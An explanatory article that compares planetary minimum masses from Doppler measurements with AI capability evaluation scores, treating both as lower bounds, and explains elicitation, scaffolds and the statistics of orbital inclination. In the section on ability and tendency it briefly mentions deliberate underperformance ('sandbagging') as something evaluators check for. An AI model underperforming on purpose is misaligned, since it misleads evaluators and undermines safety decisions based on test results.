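# Capability evaluations as lower bounds, compared with the minimum masses of planets

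## What do a planet's minimum mass and an AI test score have in common?

A planet's minimum mass and an AI model's test score may both be lower than the value people want to know. The minimum mass is the smallest mass that fits the observed motion of the planet's star, and the planet may be heavier. The test score comes from a capability evaluation, which is a test meant to find out what the model can do, and the model may be capable of more than its score shows.

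### How a planet moves its star

A planet and its star both orbit their common centre of mass. The star is far heavier, so that point lies close to the star's centre, and the planet's orbit is wide while the star's is small. Jupiter moves the Sun at about 13 metres per second, in an orbit that takes almost twelve years. The Earth moves the Sun at about 9 centimetres per second.

Astronomers rely on this small motion because they can seldom see planets around other stars directly. The Sun is about a billion times as bright as the light that any of its planets reflects, and other stars outshine their planets in much the same way. Astronomers usually can't see the star change position in the sky either, because its loop is tiny and it is very far away, but they can measure its speed from its light.

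To do so, they pass the light through a spectrograph, an instrument that spreads it out by wavelength, from blue to red. Narrow dark lines cross the spectrum where chemical elements in the star's atmosphere, such as iron or calcium, absorb light. Physicists know from laboratory measurements where each line lies when the source is at rest. A star's motion towards the Earth compresses its light waves and shifts every line slightly towards the blue, while motion away stretches the waves and shifts the lines towards the red. This is the Doppler effect, which also makes an ambulance siren drop in pitch as it passes. The size of the shift gives the star's radial velocity, its speed towards or away from the observer.

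The shifts are very small. Trifonov's review *Radial velocity technique* (2024) puts the precision of many current instruments at one metre per second or better, which is about walking pace. A star's steady drift through the Galaxy also shifts the lines, so astronomers subtract it and look for a change that repeats. A diagram in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finding planets using the radial velocity method* (2019) shows a star's velocity rising and falling once every 4.2 days, the period of the planet that Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found around the star 51 Pegasi in 1995. Their discovery set off the modern search for planets of other stars.

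A repeating shift is good evidence of an orbiting body, though not proof. Stars have brighter and darker patches that come in and out of view as they rotate, and these can imitate the signal of a small planet, as The Planetary Society's *Color-Shifting Stars* explains.

### Why part of the motion stays hidden

The Doppler effect depends only on motion along the line of sight, the straight line between the observer and the star. For example, someone standing beside a merry-go-round, at the height of a child riding it, sees the child repeatedly come closer and move away. Someone directly overhead sees the child go round just as fast but stay at the same distance. If the overhead observer could measure only changes in distance, they would detect no motion.

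Astronomers cannot tell from the spectrum alone how a planet's orbit is tilted. This tilt, called the inclination, runs from 0 degrees for an orbit seen face-on to 90 degrees for one seen edge-on. In an edge-on orbit, the star's full speed shows up in the spectrum at some point in each circuit. In a face-on orbit, none of it does, and the planet goes unnoticed however massive it is. Most orbits lie somewhere between, so the spectrum shows only part of the star's motion, and the rest is across our line of sight.

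Suppose two similar stars show exactly the same pattern of shifts. One might have a light planet on an edge-on orbit, so the shifts show the star's full speed. The other might have a much heavier planet that moves its star much more, but mostly sideways, because the orbit is tilted far from edge-on. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the spectra alone.

Astronomers calculate the mass the planet would have if its orbit were edge-on. With any other tilt, they would have measured only part of the star's motion, and a heavier planet would be needed to cause the full motion. The edge-on mass is therefore the minimum mass (written *m* sin *i*, where *i* is the inclination). The true mass could be higher, which matters because mass is the main thing that separates a planet from a small star. The Planetary Society notes that astronomers rarely know the true inclination, and that some "planets"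 found by this method may be too massive to be planets.

### What an AI model is, and how people test one

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Nearly all the models in the news today learned from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers feed a model enormous amounts of text, images or sound while an algorithm keeps adjusting the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, so that it makes fewer mistakes. Further rounds of training then make the model more useful for particular purposes.

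Nobody programs such a model's abilities by hand, so nobody has a list of them. Even developers often find it hard to predict what a newly trained model will be able to do, so they have to test it.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes capability evaluations as tests of what AI systems can and cannot do, in areas ranging from mathematics and legal reasoning to deception. Some of these tests serve public safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among leading AI developers, covers tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. In tests like these, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

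*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines the parts of an evaluation. A task is a single problem with a stated condition for success, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader decides how well the attempt went, and can be a piece of code, a second AI model with a marking scheme, or a human expert. In one of the guide's examples, the model has to fix a security hole that lets people log in to a program with an empty password. The grader then runs the repaired program and checks that it refuses an empty password. An evaluation usually contains many such tasks, and the score is often the share that the model solved.

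A model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next because its outputs vary. Evaluators therefore run several trials and have to choose how to count them. A model that succeeds in three out of four attempts on average will pass about 98% of the time if it needs only one success in three attempts, but about 42% of the time if all three must succeed.

A model sometimes fails a task because the task is broken. Anthropic warns that this is the usual cause when a leading model fails on every one of many trials. In the first round of *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test of how well 67 models could multiply, no model was marked right on the hardest problem, a product of two nine-digit numbers. The answer key turned out to be wrong because the programming language used to compute it had rounded the result, so the exact product would not have matched the key.

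### Ability and tendency

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Researchers have also built tests for propensities, including risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about.

The two come apart easily. A model might be perfectly able to write a fraudulent email and yet refuse every request for one, in which case the capability is there and the tendency is not. But an evaluator has only behaviour to go on. If the model refuses the task, a simple grader records a failure, just as it would if the model had no idea how to begin. For this reason the Frontier Model Forum lists among good practices a check on whether a low score reflects limited ability, a refusal, or deliberate underperformance, which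 means that the model scored below its ability on purpose. (The field's slang for this is "sandbagging".)

### What elicitation is

A more ordinary reason for a capable model to fail is that the evaluator asked badly or held back something the model needed. In an experiment called *GPT-4 with Calc*, GitHub Next, the research group of the software company GitHub, asked GPT-4 how long something that grows by 30% a year takes to double. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, got it wrong when asked plainly. The group then had the model write the calculation as a few lines of computer code, ran the code, gave the model the result (about 2.64 years), and asked again. This time the written answer was right. Nobody had retrained GPT-4 in between. It could already work out which calculation the question called for, but it needed something else to do the arithmetic.

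When sanand0 repeated the multiplication check in June 2026, three of the newest models got every product right, including the nine-digit one. But in *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models only the bare problem to complete, and all five made frequent errors when multiplying numbers of up to four digits. Commercial products often avoid such errors by passing larger calculations to a tool. Evaluators now face this difficulty with harder tasks, such as breaking into a protected computer network, where nobody can check as quickly whether the model or the tester caused a failure.

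Elicitation is whatever an evaluator does to get a model's best performance. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists the common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The easiest is a better prompt, such as one telling the model to split the problem into steps. An evaluator can also give the model tools, such as a command line or internet access, let it produce many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another's work. Further training on similar problems also counts as elicitation if the aim is to bring out an ability the model largely has already.

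Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. Inside a scaffold, it can request a web search, receive the result, decide on a next step, and continue for hours. People who use AI every day use models in this form without noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An evaluation of an AI agent therefore tests a model and a scaffold together, and a poor scaffold can lower a good model's score.

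An evaluator's elicitation budget is the money, time, computing power, skill and access available for drawing out a model's capabilities. These budgets vary widely, both among evaluators and among the people they worry about. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A score from a week of testing by a small team may be a poor guide to what a well-funded group could get out of the same model in a year.

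### The comparison

A planet's minimum mass and an AI test score can both be read as lower bounds, meaning that the true value is at least as high as the measured one. A Doppler measurement detects only the part of a star's motion that lies along the line of sight. Because the tilt of the orbit is unknown, a planet with a minimum mass of one Jupiter may have a mass of three Jupiters. Similarly, a capability evaluation records only what a model did with the prompts, tools and time it was given. If elicitation was weak, a model that solved 40 tasks out of 100 may be able to solve 70. The comparison is only an illustration and may fail in the details.

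Whether the comparison holds depends on three things. The first is whether the number is a true lower bound. A minimum mass is one only if no tilt could make the planet lighter, and a test score is one only if a model cannot pass without having the ability. A model might do so if the questions and answers were in its training data. The second is whether anyone can reduce or measure the hidden factor. Astronomers cannot move to get a better view of a planetary system, but evaluators can write a better prompt and run the test again, although they may not know when to stop. The third is whether the likely size of the hidden factor is known. If astronomers knew that most planets are only slightly heavier than their minimum masses, they could use those figures almost as if they were the real masses. Evaluators would need to know how far scores usually fall short to add a safety margin without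 guessing its size.

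## Why does a Doppler measurement give only a minimum mass?

A star's measured speed depends on its planet's mass *m* and the orbit's tilt *i* only through the product *m* sin *i*. We can use the same geometry to calculate the odds that a planet is much heavier than its minimum mass.

### From the planet's mass to the star's speed

Take a star of mass *M* and a planet of mass *m*, a distance *a* apart, on circular orbits that take a time *P*. Kepler's third law, in the form that Newton gave it, connects the distance with the period and the total mass:

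*a*³ = *G* (*M* + *m*) *P*² / 4π²

Here *G* is the gravitational constant. Astronomers get *P* from the repeating pattern of velocities and estimate *M* from the star's light, so they can calculate the planet's distance from its star without seeing the planet.

The star's own orbit around the common centre of mass has a radius of

*r* = *a* × *m* / (*M* + *m*)

The star travels once round this circle in each period, so its speed is *v* = 2π*r* / *P*. If we substitute for *r*, and then for *a*, we get

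*v* = (2π*G* / *P*)^(1/3) × *m* / (*M* + *m*)^(2/3)

Twice in each orbit, the star moves as directly towards or away from the Earth as it ever does. Its radial speed is then *v* sin *i*, where *v* is its full speed. Astronomers call this largest radial speed the semi-amplitude, *K*, because it is half the range over which the radial velocity varies.

Real orbits are often ellipses. Their eccentricity, *e*, runs from 0 for a circle towards 1 for a very elongated ellipse, and the star speeds up each time the two bodies come close together. Luque and Standing (2026), in *Exoplanet Detection Techniques*, work through this case in full. Suppose we draw the star's velocity as an arrow from a fixed point. Over each orbit the tip of the arrow still traces a circle, but the circle is larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − *e*²) and its centre is off to one side. The sideways offset raises or lowers the whole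 velocity curve without changing its range, so only the larger circle affects *K*:

*K* = (2π*G* / *P*)^(1/3) × *m* sin *i* / (*M* + *m*)^(2/3) × 1/√(1 − *e*²)

A planet with an *m* sin *i* of one Jupiter mass, on a circular one-year orbit around a star like the Sun, gives a *K* of 28.4 metres per second. The Earth has about 1/318 of Jupiter's mass, so it moves the Sun at 9 centimetres per second. *K* is inversely proportional to the cube root of the period, so the same Jupiter-mass planet on an eight-year orbit would give half the signal.

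### The mass function

We can rearrange the formula so that everything the velocities provide is on the right:

(*m* sin *i*)³ / (*M* + *m*)² = *P* *K*³ (1 − *e*²)^(3/2) / 2π*G*

Astronomers call this quantity the mass function. It has the units of a mass, but it isn't the mass of anything in the system. *A Posteriori Transit Probabilities* (Stevens and Gaudi, 2013) points out that it is the only physical quantity that can be derived from the star's velocities without further assumptions. The left side contains three unknowns, *M*, *m* and *i*. An estimate of the star's mass removes one and leaves one equation for the other two.

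To find the minimum mass, astronomers set sin *i* to 1, its value for an edge-on orbit, and solve for *m*. Because *m*³ / (*M* + *m*)² increases with *m*, any smaller value of sin *i* requires a larger *m* to match the same data. The result is therefore a lower bound on the planet's mass, provided that a single companion causes the motion and the estimate of the star's mass is correct.

Planets are so much lighter than stars that astronomers usually leave *m* out of the total mass. The formula then becomes simple enough to solve directly:

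*m* sin *i* ≈ *K* √(1 − *e*²) × (*P* / 2π*G*)^(1/3) × *M*^(2/3)

The shortcut gives a value that is too low by a factor of (1 + *m*/*M*)^(2/3). For Jupiter and the Sun, the error is 0.06%. For a companion of 13 Jupiter masses, near the usual boundary between planets and brown dwarfs (objects between planets and stars in mass), it is 0.8%. It reaches about 7% when the companion has a tenth of the star's mass. Byrne and Bonsor (2026), in *The true masses of radial-velocity exoplanets constrained by stability*, checked five planetary systems and found an error of at most 0.1%.

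So the approximation is safe for planets. But the *m* in the error factor is the companion's true mass, which can be large even when the minimum mass is small. For example, the approximation fails for the star HD 114762, whose supposed planet has about a fifth of the Sun's mass, according to *Joint Constraints on Exoplanetary Orbits from Gaia DR3 and Doppler Data* (Winn, 2022).

### The case of 51 Pegasi b

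51 Pegasi b, the planet that Mayor and Queloz found in 1995, has a period of 4.23 days and an almost circular orbit. The *Catalog of Nearby Exoplanets* lists its star at 1.09 times the mass of the Sun, and *Detection of molecular absorption in the dayside of exoplanet 51 Pegasi b?* (2013) quotes a semi-amplitude of 55.94 metres per second.

Kepler's third law puts the planet about 7.9 million kilometres from its star, much closer than Mercury is to the Sun. The discovery paper, *A Jupiter-mass companion to a solar-type star* (1995), gives the distance as "about eight million kilometres". The formula for *m* sin *i* gives a minimum mass of 0.47 Jupiter masses. If the orbit is edge-on, the star moves around a circle with a radius of about 3,260 kilometres, roughly half the radius of the Earth.

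Other tilts fit the same measurement equally well:

| Inclination | sin *i* | Star's full speed | Planet's mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (edge-on) | 1 | 56 m/s | 0.47 Jupiter masses |
| 30° | 0.5 | 112 m/s | 0.94 Jupiter masses |
| 5° | 0.087 | about 640 m/s | 5.4 Jupiter masses |

An observer on Earth would measure a *K* of 56 metres per second in all three cases. The planet at 5 degrees is more than eleven times as heavy as the one at 90 degrees and moves its star more than eleven times as fast, but nearly all of the extra motion is across the line of sight.

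### Why better velocities leave the tilt unknown

Astronomers fit a curve to the measured velocities. In Winn's version of the equation, the curve depends on *K*, the period, the eccentricity, the direction in which the ellipse points within its own plane, the time of closest approach, and a constant for the star's steady drift. It does not depend separately on the inclination. Any two combinations of mass and inclination that give the same *K* predict the same velocity at every moment, so even perfectly precise velocity measurements could not tell them apart, however long they continued.

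Three decades of measurements of 51 Pegasi b have made its minimum mass more precise without making any tilt of its orbit more or less likely. Mayor and Queloz's announcement, *51 Pegasi*, gave *K* as 59 metres per second, with an uncertainty of 3, and a minimum mass of 0.47 Jupiter masses. *The ELODIE survey for northern extra-solar planets III* gave 0.468 from 153 velocities measured over nine years. The 2006 value was 0.472, with an uncertainty of 0.039. A new fit in *periapsis* (2026), to 46 precise velocities from the Keck telescope, gives 0.478, with an uncertainty of 0.002.

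The very small uncertainty in the latest figure doesn't include any error in the star's mass, because *periapsis* held that mass fixed at 1.09 Suns. The minimum mass grows as *M*^(2/3), so a 5% error in the star's mass changes it by about 3%. In 2006, *K* was uncertain by about 1% and the minimum mass by about 8%. Most of that 8% probably came from the star's mass, so more precise velocity measurements would do little to reduce it.

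More data can resolve some other ambiguities. Luque and Standing describe how two planets on circular orbits, one with twice the period of the other, can look like a single planet on an elongated orbit. They cite an estimate by Anglada-Escudé and colleagues that the data could not rule out such a pair for about 35% of the published planets with elongated orbits. But the two arrangements produce slightly different curves, so enough precise and closely spaced measurements can distinguish them. More measurements cannot determine the tilt of a single planet's orbit, because different combinations of tilt and mass produce the same curve.

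To learn the tilt, astronomers need either a different kind of observation or a second planet close enough for the two to noticeably alter each other's orbits. Even then, estimates can differ. *51 Peg b revisited with VLT/CRIRES+* (2026) puts the tilt of 51 Pegasi b's orbit at about 50 degrees, while earlier work put it near 80. The new value would raise the planet's estimated mass from about 0.48 to about 0.62 Jupiter masses.

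### How far above the minimum the true mass is likely to be

Even when we don't know the tilt of a particular orbit, we can say how often each tilt should occur if orbits are randomly oriented. The inclination is the angle between the line of sight and an imaginary axle through the centre of the orbit, at right angles to its plane. A randomly oriented axle will seldom point almost straight at the Earth, because far fewer directions lie close to the line of sight than roughly at right angles to it. Similarly, a globe has much less surface within ten degrees of a pole than within ten degrees of the equator.

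Ho and Turner (2010) quantify this in *The Posterior Distribution of sin(i) Values for Exoplanets with M_T sin(i)*. A thin band around a sphere, at an angle *i* from the pole, has an area proportional to sin *i*, so the probability density of the inclination is also sin *i*. Adding up the bands from the pole to *i* gives 1 − cos *i*, the chance that an orbit is inclined by less than *i*.

The true mass is the minimum mass divided by sin *i* (for a small companion). It exceeds *x* times the minimum whenever sin *i* is less than 1/*x*, and the chance of that is

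1 − √(1 − 1/*x*²)

Half of all randomly oriented orbits are inclined by more than 60 degrees, so half of planets have a true mass less than 1.155 (1/sin 60°) times their minimum mass. The true mass is more than twice the minimum in 13.4% of cases, more than five times in 2%, and more than ten times in 0.5%. *Detection and Characterization of Extrasolar Planets through Doppler Spectroscopy* (2009) likewise states that the two masses agree within a factor of 2 in 87% of cases. 51 Pegasi b would have more than 13 Jupiter masses only if its orbit were within about 2 degrees of face-on, and the odds against that are roughly 1,500 to 1.

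The mean ratio is π/2, or about 1.57, which is higher than the median. To calculate it, we multiply each ratio, 1/sin *i*, by its probability density, sin *i*, and integrate over all angles from 0 to 90 degrees. The two factors cancel, so the result is just the range of angles in radians. A few planets with very large ratios raise the mean, and only 23% of planets have a ratio above it.

The ratio of a planet's true mass to its minimum mass is 1/sin *i*, which averages 1.57. *Exoplanet exploration in the context of the PLATO mission* (2025) gives the mean of sin *i* as π/4, or about 0.79, so the minimum mass is on average 79% of the true mass. The mean ratio can't be found by taking the reciprocal of 0.79, which gives only 1.27, because the mean of 1/sin *i* is not the reciprocal of the mean of sin *i*.

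Byrne and Bonsor show that the variance of the true mass is infinite, even if the minimum mass is known exactly. For large *x*, the chance that the true mass exceeds *x* times the minimum is close to 1/(2*x*²). Each time *x* doubles, planets above that ratio become four times as rare, but the squares of their ratios become four times as large. Every doubling therefore adds the same amount to the average square, which grows without limit.

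This means that nobody can describe the uncertainty as the usual mean plus or minus a standard deviation. It is better to give a percentile, such as that 95% of planets have a true mass below 3.2 times their minimum mass. In practice the tail ends, because a heavy enough companion would be a star whose light would show up in the spectrum.

All of these numbers depend on treating directions, rather than angles, as equally likely. *HD 38973 b* (2026), which reports a planet with a minimum mass of 0.22 Jupiter masses, first estimates the true mass by drawing inclinations evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. If orbits point at random, that gives far too much weight to nearly face-on orbits. It raises the chance that the true mass exceeds twice the minimum from 13.4% to 33%, and the chance that it exceeds ten times the minimum from 0.5% to 6.4%. The paper goes on to constrain the tilt with astrometry,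 so this is not its final estimate.

### Some masses are more common than others

Random orientation is a good assumption before anyone has observed the planet. Once astronomers have measured *m* sin *i*, they also know something about the tilt, and how much depends on which masses are common among planets. Ho and Turner argue that astronomers often overlook this. The effect would remain even if every observation were perfect.

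Stevens and Gaudi give an extreme example. Suppose we knew no companions existed below a certain mass, and we measured an *m* sin *i* of one tenth of that mass. The true mass would have to be at least ten times the measured minimum, so the orbit would have to be nearly face-on, even though such orbits are rare.

The general rule is similar but less dramatic. Each possible tilt implies a particular true mass, and a tilt deserves more weight if planets of that mass are common. Stevens and Gaudi work this out for power laws, in which the number of planets per unit of mass is proportional to *m*^α. The density of the inclination then changes from sin *i* to (sin *i*)^(−α). Their formulas lead to the following figures:

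| α | Planets in each successive doubling of mass | Median ratio | Chance of more than 2 times the minimum | Chance of more than 10 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Half as many | 1.09 | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| −1 | Equally many | 1.155 | 13.4% | 0.5% |
| 0 | Twice as many | 1.41 | 33% | 6.4% |

When α is −1, the results for random orientation need no correction. If light planets are more common than this implies, the true mass is likely to be closer to the minimum. When α is 0, every inclination is equally likely, so the even draw of inclinations in *HD 38973 b* would be right if planets were spread evenly over mass. When α is 1 or more, the calculation has no answer without an upper limit on the companion's mass.

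Stevens and Gaudi took masses from two computer models of planet formation and found that α is close to −1 for planets between 100 and 1,000 Earth masses. 51 Pegasi b, with a minimum of about 150 Earth masses, falls in this range, so its odds hardly change. For planets between 0.1 and 100 Earth masses, α was between about −1.4 and −1.7, which makes very high true masses less likely. Stevens and Gaudi warn that these distributions are only illustrations, because the true distribution of planet masses was poorly known.

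The correction matters most near a gap in the distribution of companion masses. Close companions of Sun-like stars are rarely brown dwarfs, while planets and small stars are more common. Stevens and Gaudi conclude that a companion with a minimum mass near the upper end of this gap is much more likely to be a small star on a nearly face-on orbit than a brown dwarf on an edge-on orbit.

Elsewhere the effect is modest. *Predicted Yield of Transits of Known Radial Velocity Exoplanets* (2018) uses Stevens and Gaudi's factors to estimate the chance that a planet passes in front of its star, which requires a nearly edge-on orbit. The chance is 12 to 19% higher than random orientation would suggest for most classes of planet, 1% lower for planets like Jupiter, and 14% lower for brown dwarfs. These figures come from the same planet-formation models, so they do not test whether the models are right.

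Ho and Turner recommend that anyone who reports a minimum mass also report a range for the true mass, such as a 95% range, and state the mass distribution they assumed to calculate it. Such a range looks less impressive than a precise minimum, but it is a better guide to what we can infer about the planet from the velocities.

### Do surveys favour edge-on orbits?

An edge-on orbit gives the largest *K* for a given planet, so surveys find such planets more easily. A detected planet might therefore seem more likely to have an edge-on orbit, and a mass closer to its minimum, than the odds above imply.

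Suppose a survey detects every planet with a *K* above 10 metres per second and misses the rest. A light planet whose *K* would be 12 metres per second edge-on is detectable only if its inclination is above about 56 degrees, so the survey misses 45% of such planets. A heavy planet whose *K* would be 100 metres per second edge-on is detectable at almost any inclination. The light planets in the survey's catalogue are therefore closer to edge-on, on average, than light planets in general.

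Suppose the survey finds a planet with a *K* of 11 metres per second. It could be the light planet at an inclination of 66 degrees or the heavy one at 6 degrees. Both give the same signal, so the survey would have detected either, and the detection does not favour one over the other. If the chance of detection depends only on *K* and on other properties that can be measured from the velocities, such as the period, it cancels out of the calculation for any individual planet. Byrne and Bonsor also assume that detectability depends only on *K* when they estimate what earlier observations of the star HD 215152 could have missed.

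The cancellation may not be perfect. Fast rotation blurs a star's spectral lines, but much less when we view the star from above a pole. If planets tend to orbit above their stars' equators, a star whose planet has a nearly face-on orbit would have sharper lines, making a small *K* a little easier to detect. This would slightly favour heavier planets.

Detection bias matters more when astronomers use a catalogue to estimate how common each mass is. A survey misses many light planets, so a simple count makes them look rarer than they are. An α estimated from that count would be too high and would overstate the chance that a planet's true mass is far above its minimum.

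Choosing planets from a finished catalogue can also introduce a bias. Ho and Turner give the example of someone looking for the lightest known planets by picking the lowest values of *m* sin *i*. This selects for low values of sin *i* as well as low masses. For some distributions of planet masses, most of the planets at the very bottom of the list would be heavier ones on nearly face-on orbits.

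## Can the inclination be found in another way?

Doppler data from a star with a single companion contain no information about the tilt of the companion's orbit, but several other kinds of observation do. Each works only for some planets. Where one works, astronomers can replace the lower bound on the planet's mass with a measured mass, which is occasionally many times larger.

### Planets that cross their stars

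If an orbit is close enough to edge-on, the planet passes in front of its star once per orbit and blocks a little of the light. Astronomers call this a transit. On a circular orbit of radius *a* around a star of radius *R*, a transit happens when cos *i* is less than about *R*/*a*. For a star the size of the Sun and a planet as close in as 51 Pegasi b, the inclination must be above 85 degrees. The true mass is then within 0.4% of the minimum mass, so observing a transit is almost enough to determine it. The duration of the dip narrows the range of possible inclinations further, because a planet that crosses near the edge of the star's disc takes less time than one that crosses the middle.

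Most planets never transit. For randomly oriented orbits, the chance is *R*/*a*, or about 9% at the distance of 51 Pegasi b and 0.5% at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Byrne and Bonsor estimate that about 1% of planetary systems are tilted the right way for transits. The nearest known transiting planets are 21 light years away. Of the 67 known planets closer than that, nearly all were found by radial velocity measurements.

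The absence of a transit excludes only a narrow range of tilts near edge-on, but it is more useful when another planet in the system does transit. The innermost planet of HD 158259 crosses the star, but the other planets don't. If all the orbits lie in roughly the same plane, that plane must be inclined by between 80 and 83 degrees.

### Light from the planet itself

A few planets are bright enough and far enough from their stars for a telescope to photograph them separately. Most of these are young giants that still glow with the heat of their formation. Photographs taken over several years show the planet's path, and the shape of the path gives the orbit's tilt. A circular orbit looks like a circle face-on and like an ellipse that narrows as the view approaches edge-on. The ratio of the ellipse's short axis to its long axis is cos *i*. If the orbit is elongated, astronomers also need to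 know how the planet's speed changes along the path.

Hobbs (2026), in *ExoPlanetLab*, explains how photographs can also remove the need to estimate the star's mass from its light. The size of the planet's orbit around the star and its period give the combined mass of the star and planet through Kepler's third law. The size of the star's own small orbit then shows how that mass is divided between them.

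Planets very close to their stars can't be photographed separately, but some are hot enough for astronomers to detect their spectral lines in the combined light of star and planet. These lines are extremely faint, but astronomers can pick them out because they shift back and forth by far more than the star's lines do, and in the opposite direction.

Measuring a planet's radial speed from its own spectral lines separates its mass from its inclination, because its orbital speed hardly depends on its mass. For 51 Pegasi b, the size and period of the orbit give a full speed of about 136 kilometres per second. If the planet's lines show a maximum radial speed of 134 kilometres per second, then sin *i* is 0.985 and the inclination is 80 degrees. If they show 104, the inclination is 50 degrees. Astronomers have proposed these two inclinations for the planet, and they differ by about 30 kilometres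 per second in the motion of very faint lines.

The planet's mass follows from the balance between the two bodies. Each one's speed is inversely proportional to its mass, and the tilt reduces both radial speeds by the same factor, so it cancels:

*m* / *M* = *K* / *K*ₚ

Here *K*ₚ is the planet's largest radial speed. For 51 Pegasi b, a *K*ₚ of 134 kilometres per second gives 0.48 Jupiter masses, and 104 gives 0.62.

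### Systems with several planets

Planets also pull on one another. If two heavy planets orbit close together, each gradually changes the other's orbit, and the star's velocity curve no longer repeats exactly. The strength of these pulls depends on the planets' true masses, not on *m* sin *i*, so with enough velocity measurements astronomers can work out the tilt from Doppler data alone. They have done this for the small star GJ 876, which has two giant planets with periods of about 30 and 61 days. In most systems the planets are too light or too far apart for the changes to show. If the planets transit, the same pulls can make some transits early and others late, which is often easier to measure.

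Even when nobody can detect the planets' pulls on one another, the system's survival limits how strong those pulls can be. If the orbits were too close to face-on, the planets would have to be so heavy that they would have collided or thrown one another out long ago.

Byrne and Bonsor use this argument to estimate how probable each tilt is. They take the probability of each tilt under random orientation and multiply it by the chance that the system would be stable at that tilt. Simulating a system over its whole history takes too long to repeat for thousands of combinations of masses and orbits, so they use a program called SPOCK. It simulates only 10,000 orbits and then estimates the chance that the system would last for a billion orbits. Its developers trained it on about 100,000 fully simulated systems.

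The method works best for compact systems, in which at least three planets have closely spaced periods. Byrne and Bonsor applied it to five such systems and lowered the upper limits on the planets' masses by as much as 45%. One is Barnard's Star, the nearest single star to the Sun, whose four planets have minimum masses between 0.19 and 0.34 Earth masses. If we assume only that the system is randomly oriented, the 95% upper limit for the heaviest planet is about 1.1 Earth masses. If we also require the system to be stable, each of the four planets is below 0.6 Earth masses with at least 95% confidence.

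This gives only an upper limit, because lighter planets are generally more stable and the argument cannot exclude an edge-on orbit. Combined with the minimum mass, though, it confines the true mass to a fairly narrow range without new observations. Byrne and Bonsor assume that each system is flat and that the list of planets is correct. They left out two otherwise suitable systems because other astronomers doubt that some of the reported planets exist. The true limits may be even lower, because a billion orbits is at most 20 million years for four of the five systems, much less than the stars' ages.

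### The star's path across the sky

Astrometry, which measures a star's position on the sky, applies to more planets found by radial velocity than any other way of finding the inclination. It detects the star's sideways motion, which Doppler measurements can't detect. It works for any orbital tilt, even if the planet can't be seen.

The star's orbit appears on the sky with an angular radius of

α = (*a* / *d*) × *m* / (*M* + *m*)

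where *d* is the distance from the Earth. If *a* is in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and *d* is in parsecs (one parsec is 3.26 light years), then α is in arcseconds, each of which is 1/3,600 of a degree. The results are tiny. From 50 light years away, Jupiter would move the Sun by 0.32 milliarcseconds. One milliarcsecond is about the width of a one-euro coin seen from 4,800 kilometres.

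The signal increases with the size of the orbit, whereas the Doppler signal decreases. The star 51 Pegasi, which is about 50 light years away, moves by only 0.0014 milliarcseconds if its planet's orbit is edge-on. The best instrument for this work has been Gaia, a space telescope of the European Space Agency (ESA). A single Gaia measurement of a bright star is accurate to a few hundredths of a milliarcsecond, so the motion of 51 Pegasi is far too small for Gaia to detect. Giant planets on orbits of a year or more are much better targets.

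Each time Gaia scans past a star, it measures the position precisely in only one direction, and that direction changes from scan to scan. The star also drifts through the Galaxy and appears to sway once a year because the Earth's orbit changes our viewpoint. Software first fits and subtracts these larger motions. Hobbs points out that this step also removes part of the planet's signal, because a piece of a long orbit looks much like a steady drift. An analyst has to remove the same part from the model orbit before comparing it with the data. In one of his tests, leaving out that correction made a published orbit fit the data worse than no orbit at all.

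When a planet's period is longer than the span of Gaia's observations, astronomers can compare Gaia's positions for the star with those from its predecessor, Hipparcos, about 25 years earlier. A planet can make a star's present motion differ slightly from its average motion over that time. Wallace, Wittenmyer and Horner (2026), in *Joint RV-Astrometric Analysis of two-planet system HD 65216*, used this difference for a planet with a period of 19 years and a minimum mass of 2.0 Jupiter masses. They estimate its true mass at 3.3 Jupiter masses, with an uncertainty of more than 1 in either direction. They could not tell whether the planet orbits clockwise or anticlockwise, but the estimated mass is much the same either way.

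The same approach often fails to determine the inclination. Xuan, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Dawn of the Gaia Era*, applied it to 25 giant planets of small, cool stars, all discovered by the Doppler method alone. For 13 of them, they obtained the inclination to better than 30 degrees, and therefore a true mass. They also concluded that another supposed planet, HIP 79431 b, is a brown dwarf.

### HD 114762: a planet that was a star

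In 1989, six years before the discovery of 51 Pegasi b, David Latham and colleagues reported a companion to the star HD 114762. It had a period of 84 days and a minimum mass of 11 Jupiter masses. Kiefer (2019), in *Determining the mass of the planetary candidate HD 114762 b using Gaia*, calls it the first planetary candidate found by radial velocity around another Sun-like star. If its orbit had been edge-on, the companion would have been a giant planet.

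Doubts arose within two years. A star's rotation blurs its spectral lines, because one edge of the disc moves towards us while the other moves away. In 1991, William Cochran and colleagues found so little blurring that the star's rotation speed along the line of sight could be at most about 1.5 kilometres per second, although a star of this type should rotate at about 8. The simplest explanation was that we are looking down on one of the star's poles. In that case, if the companion orbits above the star's equator, as the planets of the Solar System roughly do, its orbit must be nearly face-on and its mass much higher than 11 Jupiters.

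The argument had two weak points. HD 114762 is more than 10 billion years old, and a star that old might really rotate as slowly as 2 kilometres per second. Astronomers also later found many planets whose orbits are tilted away from their stars' equators, so the companion's orbit need not be face-on even if we see the star pole-on. A search for transits found none, but this excluded only an edge-on orbit. Thirty years after the discovery, astronomers had still not settled what the companion was.

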